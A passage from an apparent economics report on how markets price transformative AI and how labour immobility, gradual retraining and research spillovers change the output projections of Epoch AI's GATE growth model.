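In Caballero's model, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. At the high level, AI does much of the work and its owners receive much of the income. Caballero assumes that these owners save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return on their wealth. They can therefore sustain a large stock of capital that would have been unprofitable when they were poorer. But investors with accurate beliefs never move the economy from the low level to the high one, because the returns along the way are too small.

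Overconfident investors might. Suppose they believe that AI capital will earn an extra return of x₀ a year that doesn't exist. They bid up the price of capital, and companies respond by building more. Disappointing results then gradually wear down the belief:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

The speed of learning, h₀, is higher when investors start out less sure of their belief or when the evidence is clearer. The mistaken belief takes four years to halve when h₀ is 0.25, and one year when h₀ is 1. If the economy builds enough capital before the belief gets too weak, it continues to the high level even after prices correct. If investors learn too quickly, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

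Investors who are less certain change their minds faster, which makes a lasting boom less likely. Wages never fall below their starting level in either case. Capital owners bear the losses, because they invested for returns that did not arrive.

Caballero's figures are illustrations, not estimates, so they can't be used to tell whether today's AI spending is near the threshold. The result also depends on the assumption that owners save more as they get richer. Without it, the economy would have only one steady state, and a boom based on a mistake would have no permanent effect.

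### What bond yields say about beliefs

The models' results differ partly because they assume different investor beliefs, so it would help to know what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates should give some indication. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, so either belief should push real interest rates up.

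Rates are still far below the levels in these models. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7% in May 2026. Maresca's model gives 30-year rates of 5.7% to 7.2% without rivalry and more than 12% with it. Either investors don't share the forecasts that Maresca used, or the link between growth and interest rates is weaker than these models assume. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that across countries, medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. Earlier studies, mostly of shorter-term rates, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

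Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, instead looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. They found that long-term US yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that the releases had made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of "doom" or "bliss". Doom and bliss affect yields in the same way, because money loses its value to investors both if everyone is dead and if nobody lacks anything.

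The later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and sorts them by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the expected date moved earlier. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. The table shows the probability of changes at least this large occurring by chance, corrected for testing many kinds of bond.

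| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The pattern has the same direction when any one, two or three releases are dropped, and after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. But there are reasons to doubt that AI caused it. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, and every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of one, so the longer window has no ordinary days in 2025 to compare with. Andrews and Farboodi try to separate the overlapping effects statistically, but their method works fully only if yields respond to every release in the same way. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Leaks could explain this, but so could unrelated news.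 Neither the US stock market as a whole nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, moved in a consistent direction.

Even if AI news caused the fall, it is unclear what the fall means. Under the simplest model, with a risk aversion of 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Faster AI progress would be an odd reason for investors to expect slower growth, and several economists have offered other explanations.

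In Maresca's later model, where households differ, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). The contrast with Maresca's 2025 results shows how little economists can infer from interest rates without knowing who gains from AI. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and a co-author also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. They suggest that good news about AI makes US government debt safer by improving the government's finances. Caballero attributes the fall in yields to investors expecting wealthy owners of AI to save more in the future.

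*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) might help to choose between these explanations. It compares releases of closed models with releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. This would make sense if closed models concentrate gains among people who save a lot, while open models spread them more widely. An explanation based only on government finances would need a reason why open models don't help the government too.

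### What share prices say about beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi focus on bonds because share prices are harder to interpret. A share's price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently, while the price of a safe bond changes only for the second reason.

A large fall in share prices doesn't require a large change in beliefs, either. In the simplest model of share prices,

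price = dividend / (r − g)

where r is the return that investors require and g is the long-run growth rate of dividends. Wachter and Wachter estimate that for the US market as a whole in May 2026, r was about 8% and g about 7%, a gap of 1.06 percentage points. If that gap widened to 1.41 points, prices would fall by a quarter. Investors would only need to lower their forecast of long-run growth by about a third of a percentage point, or raise their required return by the same amount. Wachter and Wachter also use this growth rate to estimate that AI has about a 4% chance of a productivity jump in each year after 2030. A fall of a quarter in the whole market would barely change that estimate.

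A fall in AI share prices also doesn't show which belief changed. Investors might expect less from the technology, or the same progress with more of the profits going to customers. In Chen's model, AI shares would also fall if households became less afraid of losing their wages, which would be good news for most people. In Caballero's model, the lasting effect of a correction depends less on how far prices fall than on how much companies have already built.

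## What happens to output if displaced workers cannot change tasks?

Investors' returns from partial automation depend on whether workers displaced by AI can move to tasks that still need people. Their movement eases bottlenecks in those tasks, which otherwise limit output however much AI labour is available elsewhere. Workers move freely between tasks in GATE's baseline but cannot move at all under its labour add-on.

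### Two extremes

In the baseline, the planner spreads workers evenly over the tasks that AI can't yet do, because all tasks enter the production function in the same way. Models of automation commonly assume that workers can move freely. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for instance, workers move freely between private companies and public services within a country, so all workers in that country earn the same wage.

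With no movement, *GATE* treats each worker as having skills for a single task from birth. The workforce starts out divided equally between all tasks, and the number of people on task i then changes only with population growth:

Lᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(0) e^(gt)

Here g is the population growth rate, 0.25% a year by default. The equation applies to automated tasks too, so new workers keep joining tasks that AI took over years earlier. This is more extreme than assuming that displaced workers can't retrain, because in reality young people can choose a different occupation from the start.

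Epoch AI's documentation calls neither setting realistic and offers the two extremes as a simple way to see how much labour frictions matter. Other models let workers move gradually, but in GATE this would make the planner's problem much harder. Suppose retraining takes a year, and a displaced driver could become either a cook or a nurse. Cooking might be the better use of the driver's time today, but not if AI will be able to cook in two years. The planner would therefore need to know when AI will take over each task. That date depends on how much the planner spends on AI, and the value of this spending depends on which tasks workers are doing.

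If workers can move freely between tasks or cannot move at all, the software only has to keep track of the total population. In the first case the planner can fully reverse any choice a year later, and in the second there is no choice to make. If workers moved gradually, the software would also have to track how many people work on each task, and it currently represents human labour at 100 points along the range of tasks.

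### How much movement adds

The difference between the two settings follows from GATE's formula for combined labour, T. Suppose that each task starts with one unit of human labour, so that T = 1, and that AI then supplies unlimited labour on a fraction f of tasks. Since ρ is negative, an unlimited quantity raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the sum. With no movement, each of the remaining tasks still has one unit of labour:

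T = ((1 − f) × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

With free movement, the same people are spread over fewer tasks, so each remaining task has 1/(1 − f) units:

T = ((1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

Free movement therefore multiplies T by 1/(1 − f), the factor by which the number of people on each remaining task increases. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive an equivalent expression from a separate model in which workers also move freely.

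If ordinary capital is held fixed, output is proportional to the labour term T raised to the power 0.65. So at GATE's default ρ of −0.65, output relative to its starting level is 1/(1 − f) if displaced workers cannot change tasks and 1/(1 − f)^1.65 if they can move freely.

| Tasks automated | Output, no movement | Output, free movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.57 |
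| 80% | 5.0 | 14.2 | 2.85 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 4.47 |

These figures are measured from an economy with no automation, whereas GATE starts with AI doing about 10% of tasks. From GATE's starting point, raising that share to 50% multiplies output by 1.8 if displaced workers cannot change tasks and by 2.6 if they can move freely.

An example in Epoch AI's documentation can be used to check the formula. At a ρ of −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of tasks raises "total output" 2.25-fold if nothing else changes. The no-movement formula also gives a 2.25-fold increase, but in T rather than in output. With capital fixed and GATE's default exponents, output would rise only about 1.7-fold.

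Holding capital fixed understates the long-run gain from letting workers change tasks. More labour makes machines and buildings more productive, so the planner builds more of them. If capital eventually grows in proportion to output, output grows in proportion to T. With half of all tasks automated, output would be 2.9 times its starting level if workers cannot move and 5.8 times if they can move freely. The ratio between the two is 2, compared with 1.57 when capital is fixed.

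Growth may not speed up much even if workers can change tasks freely. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which they describe as very preliminary, output is only 4% higher after 20 years, and 19% higher after 40, than it would have been with constant growth. They calibrate their model to past automation in the United States, which was slow, and workers can't concentrate on the remaining tasks faster than machines take over the others.

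### Stronger bottlenecks

ρ is one of GATE's less certain parameters. The table shows how the results for 50% automation change when tasks are harder to substitute for each other. A ρ of −1 matches Jones and Tonetti's baseline, and −5 is the lowest value GATE allows.

| Substitution parameter (ρ) | Output, no movement | Output, free movement |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 2.00 | 3.14 |
| −1 | 1.57 | 2.46 |
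| −2 | 1.25 | 1.97 |
| −5 | 1.09 | 1.72 |

Output with free movement is 1.57 times output with no movement in every row, because the factor 1/(1 − f) doesn't contain ρ. But movement accounts for more of the total gain as bottlenecks get stronger. When ρ is −5, automating half of all tasks raises output by only 9% if displaced workers can't change tasks and by 72% if they can, so most of the gain comes from freeing workers to do other tasks.

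Golub warns that GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs greatly across the economy. For example, AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable could later replace them. The output levels in both tables depend on a constant ρ, and those for 90% automation apply it to an economy very unlike any that economists have measured. The ratio between the two settings is less fragile. If the last tasks to be automated are also the hardest to substitute for, the gain without movement could nearly stop growing, while workers who could move would keep raising output.

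Movement matters much less if tasks substitute for each other easily. Matthew Barnett's calculation for Epoch AI allows for this possibility, and assumes that half of the displaced workers move to in-person tasks. He estimates that people could do 34% of US job tasks remotely, and assumes that AI supplies 100 to 1,000 times as much labour on those tasks. In his pessimistic case, which corresponds to a ρ of −1, US GDP roughly doubles. With the same ρ, his formula, which leaves out capital, puts GDP at about 1.5 times its current level if nobody moves and 2.3 times if everyone does.

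In Barnett's optimistic case, ρ is 0.9, so abundant remote work can largely replace in-person work. GDP rises more than tenfold, and by the same formula the movement of workers changes the result by less than 2%. He considers this case more likely, partly because US GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers switched to working remotely. But most of them were doing the same jobs from home. Barnett acknowledges that the fall could have been small because many tasks were already suitable for remote work, rather than because remote tasks can replace in-person ones.

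### When AI labour is limited

The derivation assumes unlimited AI labour for convenience, but computing power is scarce early in a simulation. The output gap between the settings with and without movement is then smaller, because the automated tasks are also bottlenecks and people have less reason to leave them. If AI can do half of all tasks and supplies one digital worker for each person who initially worked on those tasks, output rises by 22% without movement. With free movement, the best plan moves only half of the displaced workers and raises output by 30%. With ten digital workers per person, output rises by 65% without movement and 132% with it.

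The amount of AI labour also determines whether an inconsistency in *GATE* matters. The text twice describes the no-movement setting as one in which displaced workers permanently leave the labour force. The production function still counts them, however, because labour on an automated task is the sum of the people and the digital workers there:

Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ

In the equations, then, displaced workers stay in their old task and work alongside AI. If they stopped working instead, one digital worker per displaced person would only replace the lost labour, leaving output unchanged, and fewer would reduce output. With ten digital workers per person, the two readings give nearly the same gain in output, 63% if people leave and 65% if they stay.

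The distinction therefore has little effect on projections for an economy with abundant AI. It matters more to anyone using the add-on to study unemployment, because the equations do not model it.

### What happens at full automation

In the derivation, the ratio between the two settings grows without limit as f approaches 1, but only because AI is given unlimited labour on every task but the last few. At full automation, no task depends on people, so it no longer matters where they work. The next table is instead based on 1,000 digital workers for each person who started out on an automated task, again with capital fixed and the default ρ.

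| Tasks automated | Output, no movement | Output, free movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 31 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 47 | 86 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 89 | 89 | 1 |

If displaced workers cannot change tasks, output is lower throughout partial automation but the same at full automation, so it has to grow faster at the end. As AI's share of tasks rises from 90% to 100%, output increases almost tenfold if workers cannot move and about threefold if they can move freely. Under GATE's default automation function, automating that last tenth of tasks takes only a 4.6-fold increase in effective training compute. An economy whose workers cannot move could therefore look fairly ordinary for longer and then change more abruptly.

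The endpoints are equal only if both economies reach them with the same capital and computing power. An economy that was poorer along the way would have less to invest, so it might get there later. Still, the pattern fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that growth becomes explosive around full automation even with all three add-ons included. They don't report a simulation with only the labour add-on, so their results don't show how much of the slowdown before that point comes from immobility.

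If AI never manages the last few tasks, the gap between free movement and no movement never closes. If AI can do at most 80% of tasks, combined labour can grow 59-fold when workers move freely, but only 12-fold when they can't move. A high ceiling on automation therefore does more harm when workers can't move, and an investor who doubts that full automation is possible has more reason to care about retraining than one who is sure of it.

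### The incentive to automate the next task

For most of the path, immobility reduces the gain in output from automating one more task, even though it makes bottlenecks tighter. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks and then becomes able to do another 1%. If displaced workers cannot change tasks, output rises by about 4% of its starting level, or $4.5 trillion a year in an economy that started at $110 trillion. If they can move freely, it rises by nearly 11%, or $11.7 trillion.

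The difference has two causes. Free movement has already made the economy larger, so removing one bottleneck adds about 6.4% of starting output instead of 4.1%. The people who used to do the newly automated tasks also move to the remaining ones, which adds another 4.2%, whereas with no movement they add nothing elsewhere.

Near full automation, the comparison reverses, and automating the next task adds more output if displaced workers cannot change tasks than if they can. In the example with 1,000 digital workers per person, automating the last 1% of tasks adds about 42 times the economy's starting output if workers cannot move, but only 3 times if they move freely. The total gain from full automation is the same in both cases, but more of it comes towards the end when workers cannot move. The reversal happens at about 97% automation in this example, and at about 80% with only ten digital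 workers per person.

GATE's planner discounts later gains, so this should reduce its investment in the early stages of automation. But an investor who is certain that full automation is coming still has a strong reason to invest, because the largest rewards come at the end. The labour add-on is therefore likely to reduce investment more when investors also doubt that AI will reach full automation.

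Companies respond to wages, so their incentives would differ from the planner's. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a company automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. GATE doesn't calculate wages, but its production function implies them if competitive employers pay people what they add to output. If half of all tasks were automated, AI labour were unlimited and workers could move freely between tasks, everyone would earn about 3.1 times the starting wage. If workers couldn't move, those on the remaining tasks would earn four times the starting wage and displaced workers almost nothing.

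If displaced workers could not change tasks, a company would then save more by replacing one of the remaining workers, even though automating the whole task would add less to total output. AI might therefore become profitable sooner, while it was still expensive to run. The same wage gap would give displaced workers an enormous incentive to change tasks, so it is plausible that they would never move only if something other than pay, such as a lack of ability or a legal barrier, kept them out.

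## How quickly do workers move in practice, and what do models with gradual movement show?

If AI can do half of all tasks, output in GATE is about a third lower when workers can't move than when they move freely. But few people are permanently unable to do other work. A displaced accountant can look for another job or retrain, and a school-leaver can decide not to become an accountant. These adjustments take from months to decades, so how much they help depends on how fast AI progresses.

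### Why moving takes time

In search-and-matching models, workers and vacancies need time to find each other. Suppose that 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find work. The unemployment rate then settles at 1.5/(1.5 + 30), or 4.8%, and the average spell of unemployment lasts just over three months. If automation doubled the rate of job loss, unemployment would rise to 9.1%. That would be painful, but search alone would delay people by only months, unless so many people looked at once that vacancies ran short.

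Retraining takes longer, and it pays only if the new job lasts. Suppose a course costs $80,000 in fees and lost income, and then raises pay by $10,000 a year. The worker needs eight years in the new job to break even, before counting interest. A 30-year-old has time for that, but a 60-year-old probably doesn't. If both expect AI to take over the new job within five years, the course isn't worth taking for either of them.

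Some skills don't transfer between occupations, even with retraining. Models that capture this give each worker a different productivity in each occupation, so a good accountant might be a poor electrician however high the wage. The economy then adjusts mostly through new generations, who choose an occupation before they have built up skills they would lose by switching. If a working life lasts 40 years, new entrants replace only 2.5% of the workforce each year.

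GATE's production function shows what these speeds would mean for output. Suppose AI suddenly supplies unlimited labour on half of all tasks, and a share s of the displaced workers has moved to the other half (counting new entrants who take the place of retiring displaced workers). With capital fixed and the default parameters, output relative to its starting level is

Y = 2 × (1 + s)^0.65

| Years since automation | Only new entrants choose the remaining tasks | A tenth of displaced workers also move each year |
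|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.86 |
| 20 | 2.60 | 3.08 |
| 40 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

If only new entrants adjust, the economy has about a quarter of the gain from free movement after ten years. If a tenth of displaced workers also move each year, it has about three quarters. So free movement is a decent approximation if AI takes several decades to spread. If AI takes five years, GATE's no-movement setting is more accurate for workers whose skills don't transfer.

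### Wages can collapse even when workers move freely

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that automation can make wages collapse even if workers can do any task and move between tasks at no cost. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The model ranks tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, and the range of tasks machines can do grows exponentially.

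Workers earn more than machines as long as labour is scarce, which is true when

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

K/L is the amount of capital per worker, measured so that one unit of capital does as much work on an automated task as one person. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. When K/L is 10, labour stops being scarce once Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond that point, there are so few human-only tasks that some people return to tasks machines can do, and every worker earns the same as a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where tasks are very hard to substitute for each other, wages rise until machines can do more than 80% of tasks, then suddenly drop by about 85%.

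More capital per worker makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. When full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

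Korinek and Suh leave the costs of moving for later work, but one of their extensions resembles GATE's no-movement setting. In that extension, each worker can do tasks only up to a certain complexity. Once AI passes that level, the worker earns the same as a machine, while people who can do harder tasks earn more. The gap keeps growing if there are always harder tasks that AI can't do, because ever fewer people can do them.

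*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) goes further and assumes that compute can reproduce all economically valuable work. People with a given skill can do only their own set of tasks, but compute can be used for any task. A person's wage eventually approaches the value of the compute needed to reproduce their work. If a nurse's work takes twice as much compute to reproduce as a driver's, the nurse eventually earns twice as much, and retraining the driver as a nurse raises output only by the value of the extra compute this saves.

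Movement between occupations therefore affects what individuals earn but not long-run growth, which comes from adding compute. Labour's share of income approaches zero whether or not anyone retrains. This fits GATE's result that the two labour settings lead to the same output at full automation with the same capital and compute. Slow movement can still make the transition much worse.

### Should automation go more slowly?

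In GATE, a planner who can't reallocate workers invests less in early automation because the returns are lower. Several economists give a different reason to slow automation, which is that displaced workers suffer while they wait for better opportunities.

Beraja and Zorzi (2025) find in *Inefficient Automation* that companies automate too quickly when displaced workers move slowly and can't borrow much. In the model, these workers lose income early in the transition, when they have trouble borrowing, and companies don't take this into account.

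Suppose a machine costs a displaced worker $10,000 next year but raises the same worker's income by $12,000 in five years. A company that can borrow at 3% values the gain at $10,400 today and the loss at $9,700, so the machine looks worthwhile. The worker can't borrow and has cut consumption, which should recover by 10% a year. The rule that sets the required return in GATE, with the same default preferences, gives this worker a discount rate of 5% + 1.45 × 10%, or 19.5% a year. At that rate, the gain is worth $4,900 today and the loss $8,400, so the worker would prefer the company to wait.

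A loan would solve the problem in this example. Where governments can't fully make up for limited borrowing, Beraja and Zorzi find that taxing automation makes the economy more efficient, even if the government has no preference for equality. In the 2022 version, they put the welfare gain from the best policy at 4% and found that slowing automation still helped when social insurance was generous. The tax is temporary because younger people can choose occupations with less risk of automation. Zorzi has suggested that the government could end it after about 40 years.

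In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also recommend temporary taxes, on trade as well as technology, but focus on how the losses are distributed. Suppose automation halves pay in an occupation that people leave at a rate of 10% a year. If pay falls at once, the average worker loses the equivalent of five years' original pay before moving. If it falls steadily over ten years, the average loss is 3.2 years' pay, because many people leave before pay reaches the bottom. Policymakers have to weigh this benefit against ten years of smaller gains from the technology.

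A slower transition might also weaken workers' incentive to move. Lehr and Restrepo account for this in their formulas, along with existing taxes and assistance, and still find that a more gradual transition is better. They apply the formulas to Chinese import competition, the automation of routine jobs, and Colombia's 1990 trade liberalisation, and conclude that a more gradual reform would have been better in Colombia.

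Both arguments for temporary taxes depend on displaced workers eventually having better jobs to move to. If AI will soon do every task, a delay postpones their losses but doesn't give them time to reach a secure job. The 4% welfare gain is therefore weak evidence about an economy close to full automation.

Korinek and Suh find a case for slower automation even when workers move instantly. In their model, long-run wages grow fastest if a fixed share of the remaining tasks is automated each year. With their parameter values that share is 9%, which is still much faster than the historical pace, represented by 1% a year in their business-as-usual scenario. In the scenario where full automation takes 20 years, this policy makes no difference until year 14, after which wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything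 it could have produced.

### How long past adjustments took

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the rapid change in US manufacturing after 1900, which came with electricity and assembly lines, to the spread of information technology after 1980. Using census data on men aged 16 to 64, the paper measures how much more employment and wages grew in occupations more exposed to each period's new technology.

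Employment in the more exposed manufacturing occupations grew quickly between 1900 and 1920, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. After 1980, wages rose quickly in occupations that used information technology intensively, but relative employment in them hardly changed for 20 years. When it did grow, all the growth came from younger workers.

Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to skills. The tasks in the growing manufacturing occupations were fairly similar to what people in other jobs already did, whereas few people in 1980 had done anything like programming. They can reproduce both episodes in their model by changing only how readily existing workers respond to wages. The model also implies that the welfare loss from the slow transition would be a third smaller if a 1% rise in relative wages quickly drew 3% more workers into the growing occupations,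 instead of none.

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) suggest that adjustment to AI could be fast if people can use it with the skills they have, as seems to be true of language models, and slow if more advanced systems require specialised skills. But their historical evidence is about people moving towards jobs that a technology created or improved. In GATE, people have to move away from the tasks that AI takes over, and the relevant difference is between those tasks and the ones AI still can't do. If AI automates office work first, most of the remaining work could be physical or depend on personal contact, and finding AI easy to use wouldn't prepare office workers for it.

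Studies of trade give a better idea of what happens when demand for people's existing work falls. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States with different exposure to Chinese imports. To separate Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. More exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, and more people there stopped looking for work. The study found little sign of people moving away.

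In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak found an even slower adjustment in Brazil. They compared regions by how much the tariff cuts of the early 1990s affected their industries. If workers had gradually moved to better-off regions, the earnings gaps between regions should have shrunk. Instead, the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten. Their explanation is that investment also moved away over time, so the affected regions kept declining while many workers stayed.

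Most people who lose a job find another, but it often pays less. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) estimates that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling companies lost about 25% of their earnings a year in the long term. If pay reflects what people produce, GATE should count such a worker as roughly three quarters of a person in the new task. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over their careers when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' worth when it was above 8%.

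That last result is a reason to expect AI to be worse for workers than most past shocks. Displaced manufacturing workers could look for jobs in industries that were still growing. If AI displaced people from many occupations at once, far more of them would compete for the same vacancies.

### What has happened to young workers since 2022

The best-known evidence on AI comes from ADP, which processes payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of companies, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect.

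Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these companies rose by about 6%.

The pattern is fairly consistent with AI being the cause. Young people's employment fell most where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and not where they mainly use it to assist their work. The gap widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. But exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and accounting for this makes a large difference to the results. The table compares young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using companies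 with data since 2018.

| What the comparison accounts for | Difference in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

The last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI might have reduced demand for young graduates. But AI might also affect graduates most, and this comparison would then remove part of its effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive evidence, not as estimates of AI's causal effect.

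France has a similar pattern. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports on a Banque de France study that used a language model to rate the exposure of more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 8% in the least exposed. Companies don't seem to have switched to temporary contracts, since hiring on all types of contract still fell by 22% in the exposed occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*.

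About 600 of the 6,000 French companies in the study said in early 2026 that they used AI intensively. Their hiring of young people had been weaker since 2022, but their total employment had not fallen significantly compared with other companies. The survey measured AI use only at the end of the period, so it can't show whether these companies started using AI before their hiring of young people weakened.

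Other countries give more reason for doubt. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%, so any effect should be relatively easy to find there. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that researchers tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. Statistics Canada found that total employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not, although growth was generally weaker for younger and less educated employees. The OECD (2026) notes that young people's job prospects began to worsen before language models became widespread. Örebro University reports that researchers in Sweden blame the weak economy for most of the fall in job advertisements, but still think generative AI is partly responsible for the fall in young people's employment.

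AI may well have reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. There is much less evidence that it has pushed many existing workers out of their jobs.

### Fewer hires are not failed moves

In the American and French data, existing workers mostly keep their jobs, while companies hire fewer newcomers. This differs from GATE's no-movement setting, in which people whose tasks AI has already taken over cannot move to other work, so these results do not support that setting.

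Brynjolfsson and colleagues count hires and departures separately. Departures among young workers became less common, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. If AI were displacing these workers, more of them should have been leaving exposed occupations. The employment gap came from hiring. People also switched between more and less exposed occupations about as often as before, so the data contain no large wave of displaced workers looking for new tasks, successfully or not. French companies also saw fewer permanent contracts end, perhaps partly because French law makes dismissal difficult.

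Reduced hiring could be the start of a successful reallocation. A 22-year-old who becomes an electrician instead of a junior programmer hasn't wasted years of experience, and nobody has to lose a job. New generations adjust this way in Adão and colleagues' model. The reallocation fails only if the young people who would have become programmers don't find other work.

The American figures suggest that other occupations made up for most of the fall in exposed ones. The exposed occupations accounted for 57% of young people's employment in 2022, so their decline alone would have reduced the total by about 6%. Growth in other occupations limited the fall to 1.9%. If young people's employment had grown as fast as everyone else's at these companies, it would have been about 8% higher in June 2026. Payroll records can't show whether the missing young workers are unemployed, studying or working for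 companies outside the sample.

An economy that adjusts only through hiring also gains less from AI at first. Experienced workers stay on tasks that AI could do, so few people move to the tasks that hold back output. The loss might also grow later if people learn senior jobs by doing junior ones. Companies that save money by hiring fewer beginners today could be short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can do the senior jobs by then.

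### Will new tasks appear?

GATE divides a fixed list of tasks between people and AI. Historically, the list has grown. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, points out that new jobs made up for those lost in earlier technological revolutions. If AI also creates tasks that only people can do, displaced workers will have more jobs to move into, and human work will run out too soon in GATE.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. Prompt engineering, for example, didn't exist before generative AI, but it consists of deciding what result you want, writing instructions, reading the output and judging whether to try again, all of which people could already do. An AI that can do every basic task can therefore do any new job made up of those tasks.

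This argument is strong for the end point, if AI can do every basic task, but weaker for the transition. AI might be able to do each part of a job before it can do the whole job reliably, and companies take time to reorganise their work around it. People may also want a human to do some jobs regardless of what AI can do. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. In Restrepo's model, people may keep some work because compute is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes him as suggesting that much of today's work "may never be automated" because future growth doesn't depend on it.

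New tasks help displaced workers more the longer AI takes to learn them. Suppose new tasks equal to 2% of all work appear each year, and AI takes five years to learn each one. At any time, about 10% of work then consists of new tasks that only people can do. If AI takes only one year, the share falls to 2%. If retraining takes two years, workers in the first case can use their new skills for three years, while in the second AI learns the task before they finish retraining.

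## How does a model represent research benefits that investors do not capture?

The simplest approach is to ignore these benefits. Gullo, Page and colleagues, in *Estimating the Economic and Budgetary Effects of Research Investments*, report that many US federal agencies model research the same way as other investments, such as machinery. A company usually keeps most of the earnings from a machine it buys, but rivals can copy a better algorithm it develops. Gullo and colleagues warn that projections that treat research like other investments may not match its real effects.

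GATE gives research its own equations, but its baseline planner also counts the benefits that a company would lose to others. An optional parameter, the research wedge ξ, makes the planner invest more like a company by making it underestimate how much progress research spending will buy. The planner still values all the benefits of that progress.

### How research spending becomes progress

GATE tracks hardware efficiency, H, which is the computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year, and software efficiency, S, which is the effective computation that each actual operation delivers. Their growth rates depend on yearly research spending, I:

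g_H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^λ

g_S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^λ

As before, λ is 0.14 by default. φ determines how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves, and θ is a constant that makes the equation match current growth.

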